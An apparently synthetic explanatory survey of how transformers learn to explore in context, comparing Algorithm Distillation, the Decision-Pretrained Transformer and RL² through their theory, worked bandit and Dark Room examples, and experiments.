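# Imitated and return-trained exploration in transformers that learn in context

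## How a transformer can be trained to explore without changing its weights

In in-context reinforcement learning, a neural network improves at a task by trial and error while its weights stay fixed. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a network turns inputs into outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and changes its weights so that well-rewarded actions become more probable. An in-context learner instead takes a record of its past actions and their results as input, and the same weights produce better actions as that record grows. Much of the recent work uses transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, because a transformer takes a long sequence as input and can draw on any part of it.

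### A hidden goal in a dark room

A small test problem, Dark Room, shows what such an agent has to do. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) places an agent in the centre of a nine-by-nine grid. At each step the agent can move one square left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. One square is the goal and gives a reward of 1; every other square gives 0. The agent's input includes its own coordinates but not the goal's location. After 20 steps the episode ends and the agent returns to the centre. The goal stays in the same place from one episode to the next and changes only when a new task begins.

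Twenty steps cover at most 20 new squares out of 81, so the search can easily take several episodes. But no square is more than eight steps from the centre, so an agent that has found the goal once can walk straight to it in every later episode. Its weights are the same when it searches and when it returns, but its context (the observations, actions and rewards in its input) is different. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) write this as a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, C)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ with context $C$ while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. They call the rise in performance as $C$ gains information about the task "in-context improvement".

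Searching the room is exploration: acting in ways that yield information about the task, whether or not the agent chose the action for that reason. (Stumbling about at random therefore counts.) Walking back to the goal is exploitation, the use of that information to collect reward. Time spent on one is usually time lost to the other, and the simplest setting for studying the trade-off is a bandit. A bandit has several options, or "arms", each with an unknown average reward, and the agent picks one arm per round. The standard score is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm from the start:

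$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\mu_{a^*} - \mu_{a_k}\right)$$

Here $\mu_{a^*}$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_k}$ is that of the arm the agent chooses in round $k$. If the best arm has an average reward of 0.8 and the agent chooses an arm with an average of 0.5 for 20 rounds, those rounds add 6 to its regret.

An agent that always takes the arm with the best record so far can do badly, because after one unlucky pull it may never try a good arm again. The algorithm UCB, or Upper Confidence Bound, corrects for this by adding a bonus to each arm's average reward, with larger bonuses for arms that have had fewer pulls. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses as a benchmark a version that takes the arm with the largest value of $\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{1/n_a}$, where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward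 so far and $n_a$ is the number of pulls. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls and arm B has averaged 0.4 over four. A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.9, so UCB pulls B. B's bonus shrinks with every pull, so if B keeps averaging 0.4, the algorithm soon goes back to A.

Posterior sampling starts with a probability for every hypothesis about the task. The agent draws one hypothesis in proportion to its probability, acts as if it were true, updates the probabilities based on what happened, and draws again. Thompson sampling is the bandit case. In Dark Room a hypothesis is a goal square, so the agent would pick a square at random among those it has not ruled out, walk there, and rule out every square it passed through without reward. Once it finds the reward, only one possible goal remains, and the agent goes there every time. The agent explores because it acts on guesses while it is still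 unsure, without any bonus for gaining information.

The training methods below produce a network that behaves like a hand-designed exploration rule, such as UCB or posterior sampling, without anyone coding the rule into it.

### Algorithm Distillation

Algorithm Distillation (AD), a method from Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind, trains a transformer to predict the actions of an existing learning algorithm, called the source algorithm.

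1. Pick a task, for instance Dark Room with the goal in one particular square. Run the source algorithm on it from scratch until it has learned the task, and save the full learning history, from the first blind attempts to the final direct walks. Repeat for many tasks. For Dark Room the source algorithm was A3C, a standard method that changes a network's weights in response to reward, and the dataset held 2,000 histories.
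2. Cut from a history a stretch that spans several episodes. Train the transformer to predict every action in the stretch from what came before it.
3. Put the trained transformer into a new task with an empty context. It outputs a probability for each action, the agent takes an action drawn from those probabilities, and the result goes into the context for the next step.

The training loss adds up over every step $t$ of every history:

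$$L_{\text{AD}}(\theta) = \sum_{\text{histories}} \; \sum_{t} -\log P_\theta\!\left(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t\right)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to the previous step, $o_t$ the current observation, and $a_t$ the action that the source algorithm took next. In words, the loss is low when the transformer gives high probability to whatever the source algorithm did. Rewards appear in the formula only as part of the history, and nothing in it favours more reward over less. If the source algorithm walked away from the goal at some step, then walking away is the correct answer for that step.

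A network can learn to improve at a task even though its training never favoured actions that earn reward, because the training data shows the improvement. Over a learning history, the source algorithm's behaviour goes from aimless to direct. To predict later actions well from earlier episodes, the network has to learn how that behaviour changes in response to reward. The stretches of history it trains on need to span several episodes because the source algorithm changes little within one.

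The transformer also learns to explore by predicting the source algorithm's next action, because people built exploration into that algorithm. When Laskin and colleagues trained on bandits, the source algorithm was UCB, which gives a bonus to arms it has tried less often. Their A3C runs included an entropy bonus, a small extra term in training that keeps the agent's action probabilities spread out so that it keeps trying different actions.

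### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), from Lee and colleagues, also learns by predicting actions, and writers often mention it in one breath with AD. The actions it predicts are different ones. Each training example has these ingredients:

1. a task, drawn at random from the training tasks;
2. a set $D$ of interactions with that task, each made up of a state, an action, the next state and a reward;
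3. a query state, drawn separately, which need not follow on from anything in $D$;
4. a label $a^*$, the optimal action in the query state for someone who knows the task.

The transformer receives the interactions and the query state and has to predict the label:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{j} -\log M_\theta\!\left(a^* \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j\right)$$

$D_j$ is the first $j$ interactions in $D$, so training covers every amount of evidence, from very little to all of $D$.

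For their own version of Dark Room, a ten-by-ten grid with 100 steps per episode, Lee and colleagues filled the sets with the steps of an agent that moved uniformly at random. Each label came from a fixed rule, which was to move up or down to the goal's row and then left or right to the goal. If the recorded agent stepped left while the goal lay to the right on the same row, DPT trains the transformer to output "right", whereas AD would train it to output "left" if the recording were a learning history.

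Lee and colleagues contrast their method with AD, writing that DPT "does not distill an existing RL algorithm". Their training data supports this. In the basic bandit experiments, they shuffled the interactions before training, which would ruin a learning history but does not affect a set of evidence. The random walks in the Dark Room data contain no learning to copy.

A network trained this way explores because it samples its actions from predicted probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about the goal. When the agent starts a new task, $D$ is empty, and each finished episode is added to it. The test episodes begin in the corner of the ten-by-ten room. If every square is equally likely to be the goal, the optimal first action is a vertical move for 90 of the 100 possible goals, a sideways move for nine and "stay" for one. The best available prediction assigns probabilities in those proportions,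 so an agent that samples from it takes an action that would be optimal for some possible goal. As unrewarded squares accumulate in $D$, the prediction stops giving weight to the goals they rule out. Once $D$ contains a rewarded square, the prediction narrows to actions that lead there. This process closely resembles posterior sampling, and Lee and colleagues prove that a slightly modified DPT performs posterior sampling exactly under certain assumptions.

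This method requires someone to supply the optimal action for every training task, which is easy in a bandit or a small grid. Where nobody knows the optimal action, a trained agent can stand in for the expert. Lee and colleagues tested this in Dark Room, using labels from agents already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and interactions from those agents' own training runs. The interaction data is then the same as AD's, and only the target action differs.

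### RL²

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a network with memory directly on the reward it collected, instead of training it to predict actions. The reward was collected over a period long enough for learning to increase it. The name refers to a slow reinforcement learning algorithm that produces a fast one. The slow algorithm changes the weights over many tasks, and the fast one runs inside the network on a single task.

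1. Draw a task at random and let the network act in it for $n$ episodes in a row. Duan and colleagues call such a series a trial.
2. At each step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next within a trial and starts afresh when a new trial brings a new task.
3. After a batch of trials, use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to change the weights in the direction that raises the total reward per trial.

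In symbols, with $t$ running through all the steps of all $n$ episodes of length $T$,

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \rho_{\mathcal{M}}} \left[\sum_{t=0}^{nT-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $M$ is a task from the distribution $\rho_{\mathcal{M}}$, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. The sum is the return of the trial. Duan and colleagues note that maximising it amounts to minimising regret, which makes sense, because the best possible total for a task does not depend on what the agent does.

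Exploration is valuable because rewards are summed over the whole trial. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.6, while the other always gives 1 in half of the tasks and always gives 0 in the rest. With a single pull, the safe arm is better, since the uncertain arm averages 0.5. With two pulls, it is better to try the uncertain arm first, then stay with it if it gives 1 and switch if it gives 0. This strategy earns a total of 2 or 0.6 with equal chance, an average of 1.3, compared with 1.2 for pulling the safe arm twice. The network can learn this strategy without being shown it or told which actions are correct. If its early, partly random behaviour sometimes includes the strategy, the higher return reinforces it.

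Duan and colleagues also tried the method on a maze task similar to Dark Room. The agent sees the maze as images. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a target and loses 0.04 for each step, and the maze and target stay the same for two episodes. The best plan is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second. When the trained agent reached the target in small mazes, it took an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. It had learned to use what it found, but it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

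The network in these experiments was recurrent. It kept its memory in a list of numbers that it updated at each step, whereas a transformer would reread its whole context. The objective does not require a recurrent network. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes RL² as the first landmark among memory-based learners and traces their development to DeepMind's much larger Adaptive Agent.

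### What the signal is, and whose histories fill the context

AD and DPT learn by imitation and RL² learns from reward, but AD and RL² also differ in where their training contexts come from. AD's contexts come from another agent, while RL²'s are histories produced by its own choices. These two differences usually occur together in practice. Moeini and colleagues divide the field into supervised and reinforcement pretraining, and observe that the supervised kind uses stored datasets while the reinforcement kind usually has the learner interact with its tasks. So when an AD transformer and an RL² agent behave differently, we cannot determine from the comparison alone whether the training signal or the source of the contexts is responsible.

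In *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out that the training data contain two streams of actions, which can come from different sources: the actions in the history that the transformer takes as input, and the actions it has to predict. The source of the history can also be chosen separately when the training signal is reward, and examples exist of every combination of source and signal.

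| Training signal | Another agent's histories | The learner's own histories |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded or labelled actions | Algorithm Distillation | The mixed training of Wang and colleagues |
| Reward | The offline value learning of Tarasov and colleagues | RL² |

DPT falls in the same category as AD, which probably explains why people group them together. However, AD is trained to predict the recorded action, while DPT is trained to predict the labelled optimal action.

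In their mixed training, Wang and colleagues keep DPT's labels but change where the histories come from. A random policy in a bandit pulls all the arms about equally often, whereas a good learner soon pulls one arm nearly all the time. A transformer trained only on random histories therefore produces contexts in deployment, through its own choices, that are unlike those in its training (out of distribution). So after an early phase on histories from a fixed policy, Wang and colleagues let the current transformer generate about two thirds of the new histories, and they still label each step with the optimal action. Without this later phase, the procedure is DPT. The method therefore only partly fits the "own histories" cell, and it covers only bandit-like problems, in which an action does not affect the next situation and the optimal action is easy to compute.

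In the opposite corner, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, keep AD's transformer and its recorded learning histories but train on reward. They object that neither AD nor DPT explicitly optimises cumulative reward. In place of the next action, their transformer estimates the value of each action, the total reward to expect after taking it. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, have a recent method of the same type and write its loss, averaged over all recorded steps, as

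$$\left(\hat{Q}_t(x_t, a_t) - \left(r_t + \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_{t+1}(x_{t+1}, a')\right)\right)^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the context together with the current state. The loss moves the estimated value of the recorded action towards the reward that followed plus the best value available at the next step. Bad recorded actions do no harm, because the network learns that they were bad, and at deployment the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Since $x_{t+1}$ includes whatever the action revealed, an informative action can have a high value if the sum of rewards includes later episodes where the information is useful. During training, the learner cannot try something that isn't in the recordings and see what happens.

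The type of network also doesn't determine whether exploration is imitated or return-trained. Duan and colleagues used RL² to train a recurrent network to explore from reward. As a check, they also trained a network with the same architecture to imitate runs of the Gittins index, a strong hand-designed rule for bandits.

How a transformer was trained to explore affects whether it supports a larger claim, that training on many tasks produces convergent drives. These are tendencies, such as seeking information, that serve most goals and so might arise whatever goal a system is trained on. If a transformer trained with AD searches a dark room well, that is evidence about copying, because people built exploration into the source algorithm and the recordings already contained the search. A transformer trained with DPT has no search to copy, but its labels come from someone who knew where the goal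 was, and it can explore simply by sampling from an uncertain prediction, even though finding information never brought it any reward in training. Only an agent trained on reward can have learned to explore because exploring increased its reward. Even then, the designers chose tasks with something hidden in them and, in the case of RL², counted the reward over enough episodes to make finding it worthwhile.

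## What each training objective asks for in theory

Each of the three training objectives has an ideal solution, which is the behaviour of a network that reaches the lowest possible loss, or the highest possible return, over its training tasks. Real networks only approximate this ideal, but it shows which kind of exploration an objective pushes towards and which kind would have to come from something other than the objective.

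### What a perfect imitator does

AD and DPT use the same loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a target action. Suppose one particular context turns up many times in training, and the target is "left" in 70% of cases and "right" in the rest. A network that gives "left" a probability of $p$ has an average loss of $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.7$. In general, if $q(a \mid c)$ is the share of cases in which action $a$ is the target in context $c$, the average loss in that context is

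$$-\sum_a q(a \mid c)\log p(a \mid c) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the targets are, and the network cannot change it. The second measures the mismatch between $p$ and $q$ and is zero only when they are equal. A perfect imitator therefore gives each action a probability equal to its share of the targets.

In AD the target is the source algorithm's next action, so the ideal solution is

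$$P_{\text{AD}}(a \mid h, o) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, o)\, P_{\text{source}}(a \mid h, o, z)$$

where $h$ is the history, $o$ the current observation, and $z$ stands for anything that influenced the source's choice but does not appear in the context. If the source is UCB and the context holds the full history, nothing is hidden and the ideal solution is UCB itself. If the source is A3C, its choices depend on its current weights, which no context contains. A perfect imitator then has to infer from the recorded behaviour what those weights would probably do next, and average over the possibilities.

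The source's stage of learning can also be hidden from the transformer. Laskin and colleagues trained on stretches shorter than the full history, because the computation needed to train a transformer rises with the square of the context's length. Some stretches begin early in the source's learning and others after it has learned the task. With an empty context, the ideal transformer averages the source's behavior over all these stages.

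In DPT the target is the optimal action for someone who knows the task. Writing $\tau$ for the task and $\pi^*_\tau$ for its optimal policy, the ideal solution is

$$P_{\text{DPT}}(a \mid s, D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\, \pi^*_\tau(a \mid s)$$

This is the probability that $a$ is the best action in state $s$, given the evidence in $D$. In a bandit, drawing actions from these probabilities is Thompson sampling.

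Four years before DPT, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) described a similar way to obtain Thompson sampling in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. In their method, a network with memory acts in a task and learns to predict, at each step, what an expert who knows the task would do. They also showed that the resulting agent is optimal for the prediction loss but does not in general earn the highest return. The same limit applies to DPT.

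### DPT as posterior sampling

Lee and colleagues extend the result to tasks with several steps per episode. Posterior sampling draws one hypothesis at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. Plain DPT draws a new one at every step, so it could head towards one possible goal and then turn back towards another. For the proof, Lee and colleagues also give the transformer a series of states with the optimal action for each. In deployment, this series contains the states the agent has visited in the current episode and the actions it took there. A bandit episode is a single pull, so the series is empty and the original DPT needs no change.

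Their Theorem 1 states that, for every task $\tau$, every dataset $D$ and every sequence $\xi$ of states and actions in an episode,

$$P_{\text{DPT}}(\xi \mid \tau, D) = P_{\text{sampling}}(\xi \mid \tau, D)$$

The left side is the probability that the modified DPT produces the sequence, and the right side is the probability that posterior sampling does, with the training tasks as its prior. The theorem needs these assumptions:

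1. **Exact fit.** The transformer's predictions equal the true probabilities in the training distribution, for every possible input.
2. **Coverage.** The training distribution gives some probability to every context the agent could meet, so that the true probabilities are well defined.
3. **Compliance.** Whoever produced the actions in $D$ chose them on the basis of the observed history alone, without any other knowledge of the task.

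The first assumption is an idealisation. Lee and colleagues support it with a standard result that the average error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, if some network in the class can represent the true probabilities and training finds the best fit. Experiments, covered later, are needed to show how closely real DPT models follow posterior sampling.

The proof starts from the probability of a dataset under a given task:

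$$P(D \mid \tau) = \prod_j p(a_j \mid s_j, D_{j-1})\; T_\tau(s'_j \mid s_j, a_j)\; R_\tau(r_j \mid s_j, a_j)$$

The first factor is the probability of the recorded action, the second that of the next state, and the third that of the reward. Compliance makes the first factor the same for every task, so it cancels when we compare tasks. That leaves only the evidence from state changes and rewards, which is exactly what posterior sampling uses. Both agents therefore begin an episode with the same probabilities over tasks, and Lee and colleagues show step by step that the agents also choose each action with the same probabilities.

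Known results about posterior sampling then carry over. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the expected regret over $K$ episodes is at most

$$\widetilde{O}\!\left(\mathcal{C}\, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK}\right)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Total regret grows with the square root of $K$, so the guaranteed average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The constant $\mathcal{C}$ is an upper limit on how much more common any task is in testing than in training. A test task that never occurred in training has no finite $\mathcal{C}$, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

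Lee and colleagues also prove that any two compliant ways of collecting contexts lead to the same ideal DPT, as long as they can produce the same contexts. Random walks and the learning histories of a good algorithm would then be equally suitable. The mixed training of Wang and colleagues, in which the learner produces many of its own contexts, also leaves the ideal unchanged, since the learner does not know the task either. It does change which contexts the network is trained on, which matters when data is limited. For AD, by contrast, the choice of histories determines the ideal solution.

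An experiment on linear bandits illustrates the difference. Each of ten arms had two features that stayed the same in every task, and an arm's average reward was a weighted sum of its features. Only the weights changed from task to task, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. Lee and colleagues filled the training contexts with 200 rounds of a Thompson sampling algorithm that treated the arms as unrelated, and labelled each context with the arm that was truly best. They did not give DPT the features.

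On new tasks, DPT had clearly lower regret than the Thompson sampling in its training contexts. It nearly matched LinUCB, a version of UCB for linear bandits that receives the features. An ideal AD transformer trained on the same histories would only have reproduced the Thompson sampling in them. DPT could do better because its labels came from the true weights, which let it learn how the arms were related across a million training examples.

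The theory predicts this advantage. With $d$ features and $|\mathcal{A}|$ arms, the regret bound for DPT grows as $d\sqrt{K}$, while the bound for Thompson sampling that ignores the features grows as $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|K}$. For two features and ten arms, the second bound is about 1.6 times the first, leaving out constants and logarithms, and the gap widens as the number of arms grows.

### Why copying an informed expert fails

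Compliance excludes contexts recorded from someone who already knew the answer. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with such recordings using an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time, and a model learns to predict the recordings. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert has opened a box, the model correctly predicts the prize with certainty.

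Now the model takes the expert's place and picks a box by sampling from its own prediction. It has no information about where the prize is, but its context matches a recording in which an expert chose that box. It therefore predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, when the true chance is one half. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The hidden location of the prize is a confounder. It influenced both the expert's choice and the outcome, but it does not influence the model's choice.

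The remedy is to update differently after one's own actions. With $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what follows, the two rules are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The first is correct when the agent watches an expert. The second is correct when the agent chose the action itself without knowing $\theta$, as the notation $\text{do}(a)$ indicates. The second drops the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, so the agent learns from the consequences of its action but not from the fact that it took the action.

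Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues applied both rules to a bandit with five arms. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Under the first rule, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that it, rather than any given other arm, is the best by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. Getting no reward then multiplies those odds by $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$, so a failed pull doubles them overall. Under the second rule, only the missing reward counts, so the same pull cuts the odds to a third.

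In the three printed 20-round runs for the first rule, two agents settled on a wrong arm. One pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although only five of those pulls paid out. All three agents that used the second rule tried several arms and mostly pulled the best one by the end.

More recordings of experts do not help. If the learner picks a different action from the expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next in that task, and a recording that begins with the learner's action may come from a different task. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues instead propose counterfactual teaching, in which the agent acts, the expert then reveals what it would have done, and the loss depends only on the probability the agent gave to the expert's action. The agent's own action goes into the context. DPT also separates the actions in the context from the expert's labels, but it uses recorded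 data. Its contexts come from agents that do not know the task, and the expert supplies only the labels.

The extra input in Lee and colleagues' theorem is a useful exception. Within an episode, the modified DPT treats its own earlier actions as if an expert had chosen them. If it has just moved up, it then predicts the actions of an expert whose goal lies in that direction, so it keeps following a single guess about where the goal is. This input is cleared when the episode ends, leaving only the evidence in $D$.

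Lee and colleagues trained a second DPT on contexts that break compliance. They added extra pulls of the best arm to the bandit recordings, so the number of pulls was a clue to which arm was best. On new recordings, the original model resembled Thompson sampling, while the second resembled LCB, a cautious rule that subtracts the bonus UCB adds and so avoids arms with few pulls. Avoiding rarely tried arms makes sense when an expert made the recording, but it works against exploration when the agent made the recording itself.

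A full learning history passes the test of compliance, because the source algorithm starts with no knowledge of the task and everything it learns about the task is in the record. AD therefore avoids the problem, at least when the context holds the whole history. A stretch from late in a history can fail the test, because the source's path to the goal depends on episodes before the stretch began. In Dark Room the harm should be small. A source that knew the way would soon collect a reward, so an agent that heads in some direction and gets no reward has evidence that its actions are not those of a trained source. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues likewise expect delusions to matter little where observations are very informative about the task.

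Laskin and colleagues tested imitation of an informed expert directly. Their baseline, Expert Distillation, uses AD's transformer and loss but trains only on recordings from after the source has learned the task. In a ten-arm bandit, it did much worse than AD and RL², even on tasks like those in training. They argue that such failures occur because a network cannot learn to improve from recordings that show no learning. Confounding would produce the same kind of failure, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

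### How much data imitation needs

So far the imitator has been perfect. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, calculate how much return an imitator can lose when it learns from a limited number of recordings. Their framework covers AD and DPT together. In both, the transformer approximates the average behaviour of some expert given the history so far, and the methods differ in what that expert knows. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the total returns of the trained transformer and of the ideal imitator differ by at most

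$$c\,T^2 \sqrt{\mathcal{R}} \left( \sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\, T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon} \right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $n$ the number of recordings, $\mathcal{N}$ a measure of how many different behaviours the class of transformers can represent, $\varepsilon$ the error of the best transformer in the class, and $c$ a constant. The first term in the brackets shrinks with more recordings, and the second is small if the class can represent the ideal imitator.

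The factor $\mathcal{R}$ measures how much the contexts that the ideal imitator would produce differ from those in training. For AD it equals 1, because the same algorithm supplies the contexts and the targets. For DPT it compares Thompson sampling with whatever agent filled the contexts, and it can be very large. If that agent picks among five arms at random and the target rule is deterministic, the ratio of their probabilities is 5 in every round, and over 20 rounds the product is $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion. Contexts from a good algorithm would not change DPT's ideal solution, but the network could get close to it with far fewer examples.

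For AD, Lin, Bai and Mei point out that no number of recordings turns a poor source into a good learner. With a good source, the guarantee has two parts. If AD imitates a slightly randomised LinUCB, the regret is at most of the order of

$$d\sqrt{T}\log T + T^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\, T/\delta)}{n}}$$

The first part is the regret of the source, and the second is the regret added by imitation. They prove similar bounds for DPT in linear bandits, where the ideal is Thompson sampling, and for AD with UCB-VI, an algorithm that extends UCB to tasks with several states. In each case they also construct a transformer that closely approximates the algorithm, so the network can represent the ideal solution.

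These are worst-case guarantees, and they require a lot of data. Keeping the regret added by imitation to about $\sqrt{T}$ takes more than roughly $T^3$ recordings, multiplied by the logarithmic factor. At 200 rounds, $T^3$ is eight million, whereas Laskin and colleagues taught a transformer to search Dark Room with 2,000 histories. The guarantees also assume that training finds the best-fitting weights, which cannot be guaranteed for a real transformer. The factor $T^2$ allows for errors that build up over a long run, a problem that researchers have measured in experiments.

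### What a perfect return-maximiser does

RL²'s objective is the average return over a whole trial, for tasks drawn from the training distribution. Its ideal solution is the policy that makes this average as high as possible, which statisticians call the Bayes-optimal policy. Leaving out the discount factor, we can define it by working backwards from the end. If $V_n(h)$ is the highest return that an agent with history $h$ can expect in its last $n$ rounds, then

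$$V_n(h) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\, r + V_{n-1}(h') \mid h, a \,\right], \qquad V_0(h) = 0$$

where $h'$ is the history with the new action and its result added. The expectation runs over every task that still fits the history, weighted by its probability.

Information affects an action's value through $h'$. If the result of an action would help the agent choose better later, $V_{n-1}(h')$ is higher on average, and the action can be the best choice even if it gives no immediate reward. Information adds nothing if it would not change any later choice or if it comes in the last round. Posterior sampling does not calculate this value of information when it chooses an action.

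Finding this policy exactly is infeasible for most tasks because the number of possible histories grows too quickly, but a method called the Gittins index makes it possible for some bandits. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, used these bandits to test whether training on return leads to the ideal policy. They trained recurrent networks on two-armed bandits with 20 rounds. Because several policies can be equally good, they compared the networks' rewards with those of the optimal agent. Averaged over ten trained networks, the difference was close to zero. Networks from separate training runs behaved differently at first and then converged on the same optimal behaviour.

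Mikulik and colleagues could also use a network's memory to reconstruct most of what the optimal agent tracks, such as how often each arm has produced a reward. The results support the theory for small problems with one hidden fact per arm and a short horizon. They do not establish that a large transformer would come equally close to optimal behavior on a hard task. In bandits like these, it is also never worth pulling an arm only to learn about the others.

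*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes agents that follow the ideal policy as neutral to risk and ambiguity, although people care about both. The agents are neutral to risk because they respond only to the expected return, and neutral to ambiguity because they act in a new situation as if they knew how uncertain it was. A perfect RL² agent therefore has no special caution or curiosity in situations that its training did not prepare it for.

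### Ten doors and a sign

The ideal solutions differ in a small example. An agent faces ten doors, one of which hides a prize. The prize is equally likely to be behind any door and stays there for 20 rounds. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it opens that door. Reading a sign that identifies the right door takes one round and gives no reward.

**Posterior sampling** opens a door it has not ruled out and moves on if there is no prize. It is equally likely to find the prize on each attempt from the first to the tenth. If it succeeds on attempt $j$, it has lost $j - 1$ rounds and earns $21 - j$ in total. On average, $j$ is 5.5, so it earns 15.5.

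A posterior sampler never reads the sign. Each hypothesis it could draw places the prize behind a particular door, such as door 7, and the best action under that hypothesis is to open that door. Reading the sign is never the best action, because someone who already knows the door has no use for a sign. An ideal DPT never reads the sign either, because its labels are the actions of someone who knows the door. If its training contexts included readings of the sign, it would still learn what the sign means. Given a context in which another agent has read the sign, it would then go straight to the right door and earn 20.

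**The return-maximiser** reads the sign first and then opens the right door 19 times, for a total of 19. Trying one door before reading the sign averages only 18.2, because it earns 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise uses two rounds and earns 18. The ideal RL² policy therefore begins with an action that certainly earns no reward, because reading the sign lets it earn reward in each of the 19 rounds that follow.

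**An ideal AD transformer** reads the sign as often as its source did. If the source was Thompson sampling, the transformer never reads the sign and earns 15.5. If the source read the sign at the start of half its histories and otherwise used Thompson sampling, the transformer does the same and averages 17.25. A source like A3C would read the sign by chance now and then but soon stop, because reading itself earns no reward, and a transformer would copy that too.

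With $k$ doors, posterior sampling loses an average of $(k-1)/2$ rounds to guessing, while reading the sign always loses one. With two doors, the return-maximiser ignores the sign, as posterior sampling does, because guessing earns 19.5 on average and reading earns 19. The two strategies tie at 19 with three doors, and reading earns more with four or more.

| Ideal solution | Reads the sign | Average with ten doors | Average with two doors |
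|---|---|---|---|
| AD | as often as its source | same as its source | same as its source |
| DPT | never | 15.5 | 19.5 |
| RL² | with four or more doors | 19 | 19.5 |

The example is a variant of one in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014). In theirs, one action never gives the highest reward, but the size of its reward reveals which of $K$ other actions does. Thompson sampling and UCB avoid it because they only try actions that might be the best. Their regret grows in proportion to $K$, while an agent that takes the revealing action has the same small regret for any $K$. If the example above had 100 doors and 200 rounds, posterior sampling would lose 49.5 rounds on average, and an agent that reads the sign would still lose one.

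Russo and Van Roy designed an exploration rule that can handle such cases without working backwards from the end. At each round it minimises the squared expected loss divided by the expected information about which action is best. The sign has a loss of 1 and gives $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ of information, so its ratio is about 0.43. A door has an expected loss of 0.9 but gives only about 0.33 of information, so its ratio is about 2.5. The rule therefore selects the sign. An AD transformer with this rule as its source would also read the sign, without any training on return, so an agent that reads the sign has not necessarily learned to do so from reward.

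In many tasks this difference has little effect. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains that Thompson sampling suits problems in which testing the most promising actions is also the best way to learn which one is optimal. An ordinary bandit is such a problem, because pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. Dark Room is close to one, because the only way to find the goal is to walk to squares where it might be. In such tasks, a DPT agent and an RL² agent can explore almost equally well for quite different reasons.

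Whether the return-maximiser reads the sign also depends on the training tasks and the horizon. If the prize were behind door 1 in 90% of training tasks, the best policy would open door 1 first and read the sign only if the prize was not there, for an average return of 19.8. If a trial lasted a single round, the return-maximiser would never read the sign.

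## Experiments that compare imitators with return-trained agents

### A bandit whose good arms change sides

Training on return teaches an agent which options are usually good in its training tasks, and this knowledge can hurt its performance when the tasks change. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues tested RL² and AD, with UCB as AD's source algorithm, on such a change in a ten-armed bandit with 100 rounds. The rewarding arms had odd numbers in 95% of cases during training and even numbers in 95% of cases during testing.

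On tasks like those in training, both agents reliably found good arms. After the switch, AD still did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² failed to adapt. Giving RL² a transformer instead of its recurrent network generally didn't help.

A plausible interpretation, which the experiment did not test separately, is that knowing odd arms are usually good helps an RL² agent in training but not a transformer trained to imitate UCB. UCB's choices don't depend on an arm's position, so this knowledge would not help a transformer that sees the full record predict the next one. An RL² agent gets more reward in training if it tries odd arms first. If each task has one best arm, each odd arm has a 19% chance of being the best and each even arm a 1% chance.

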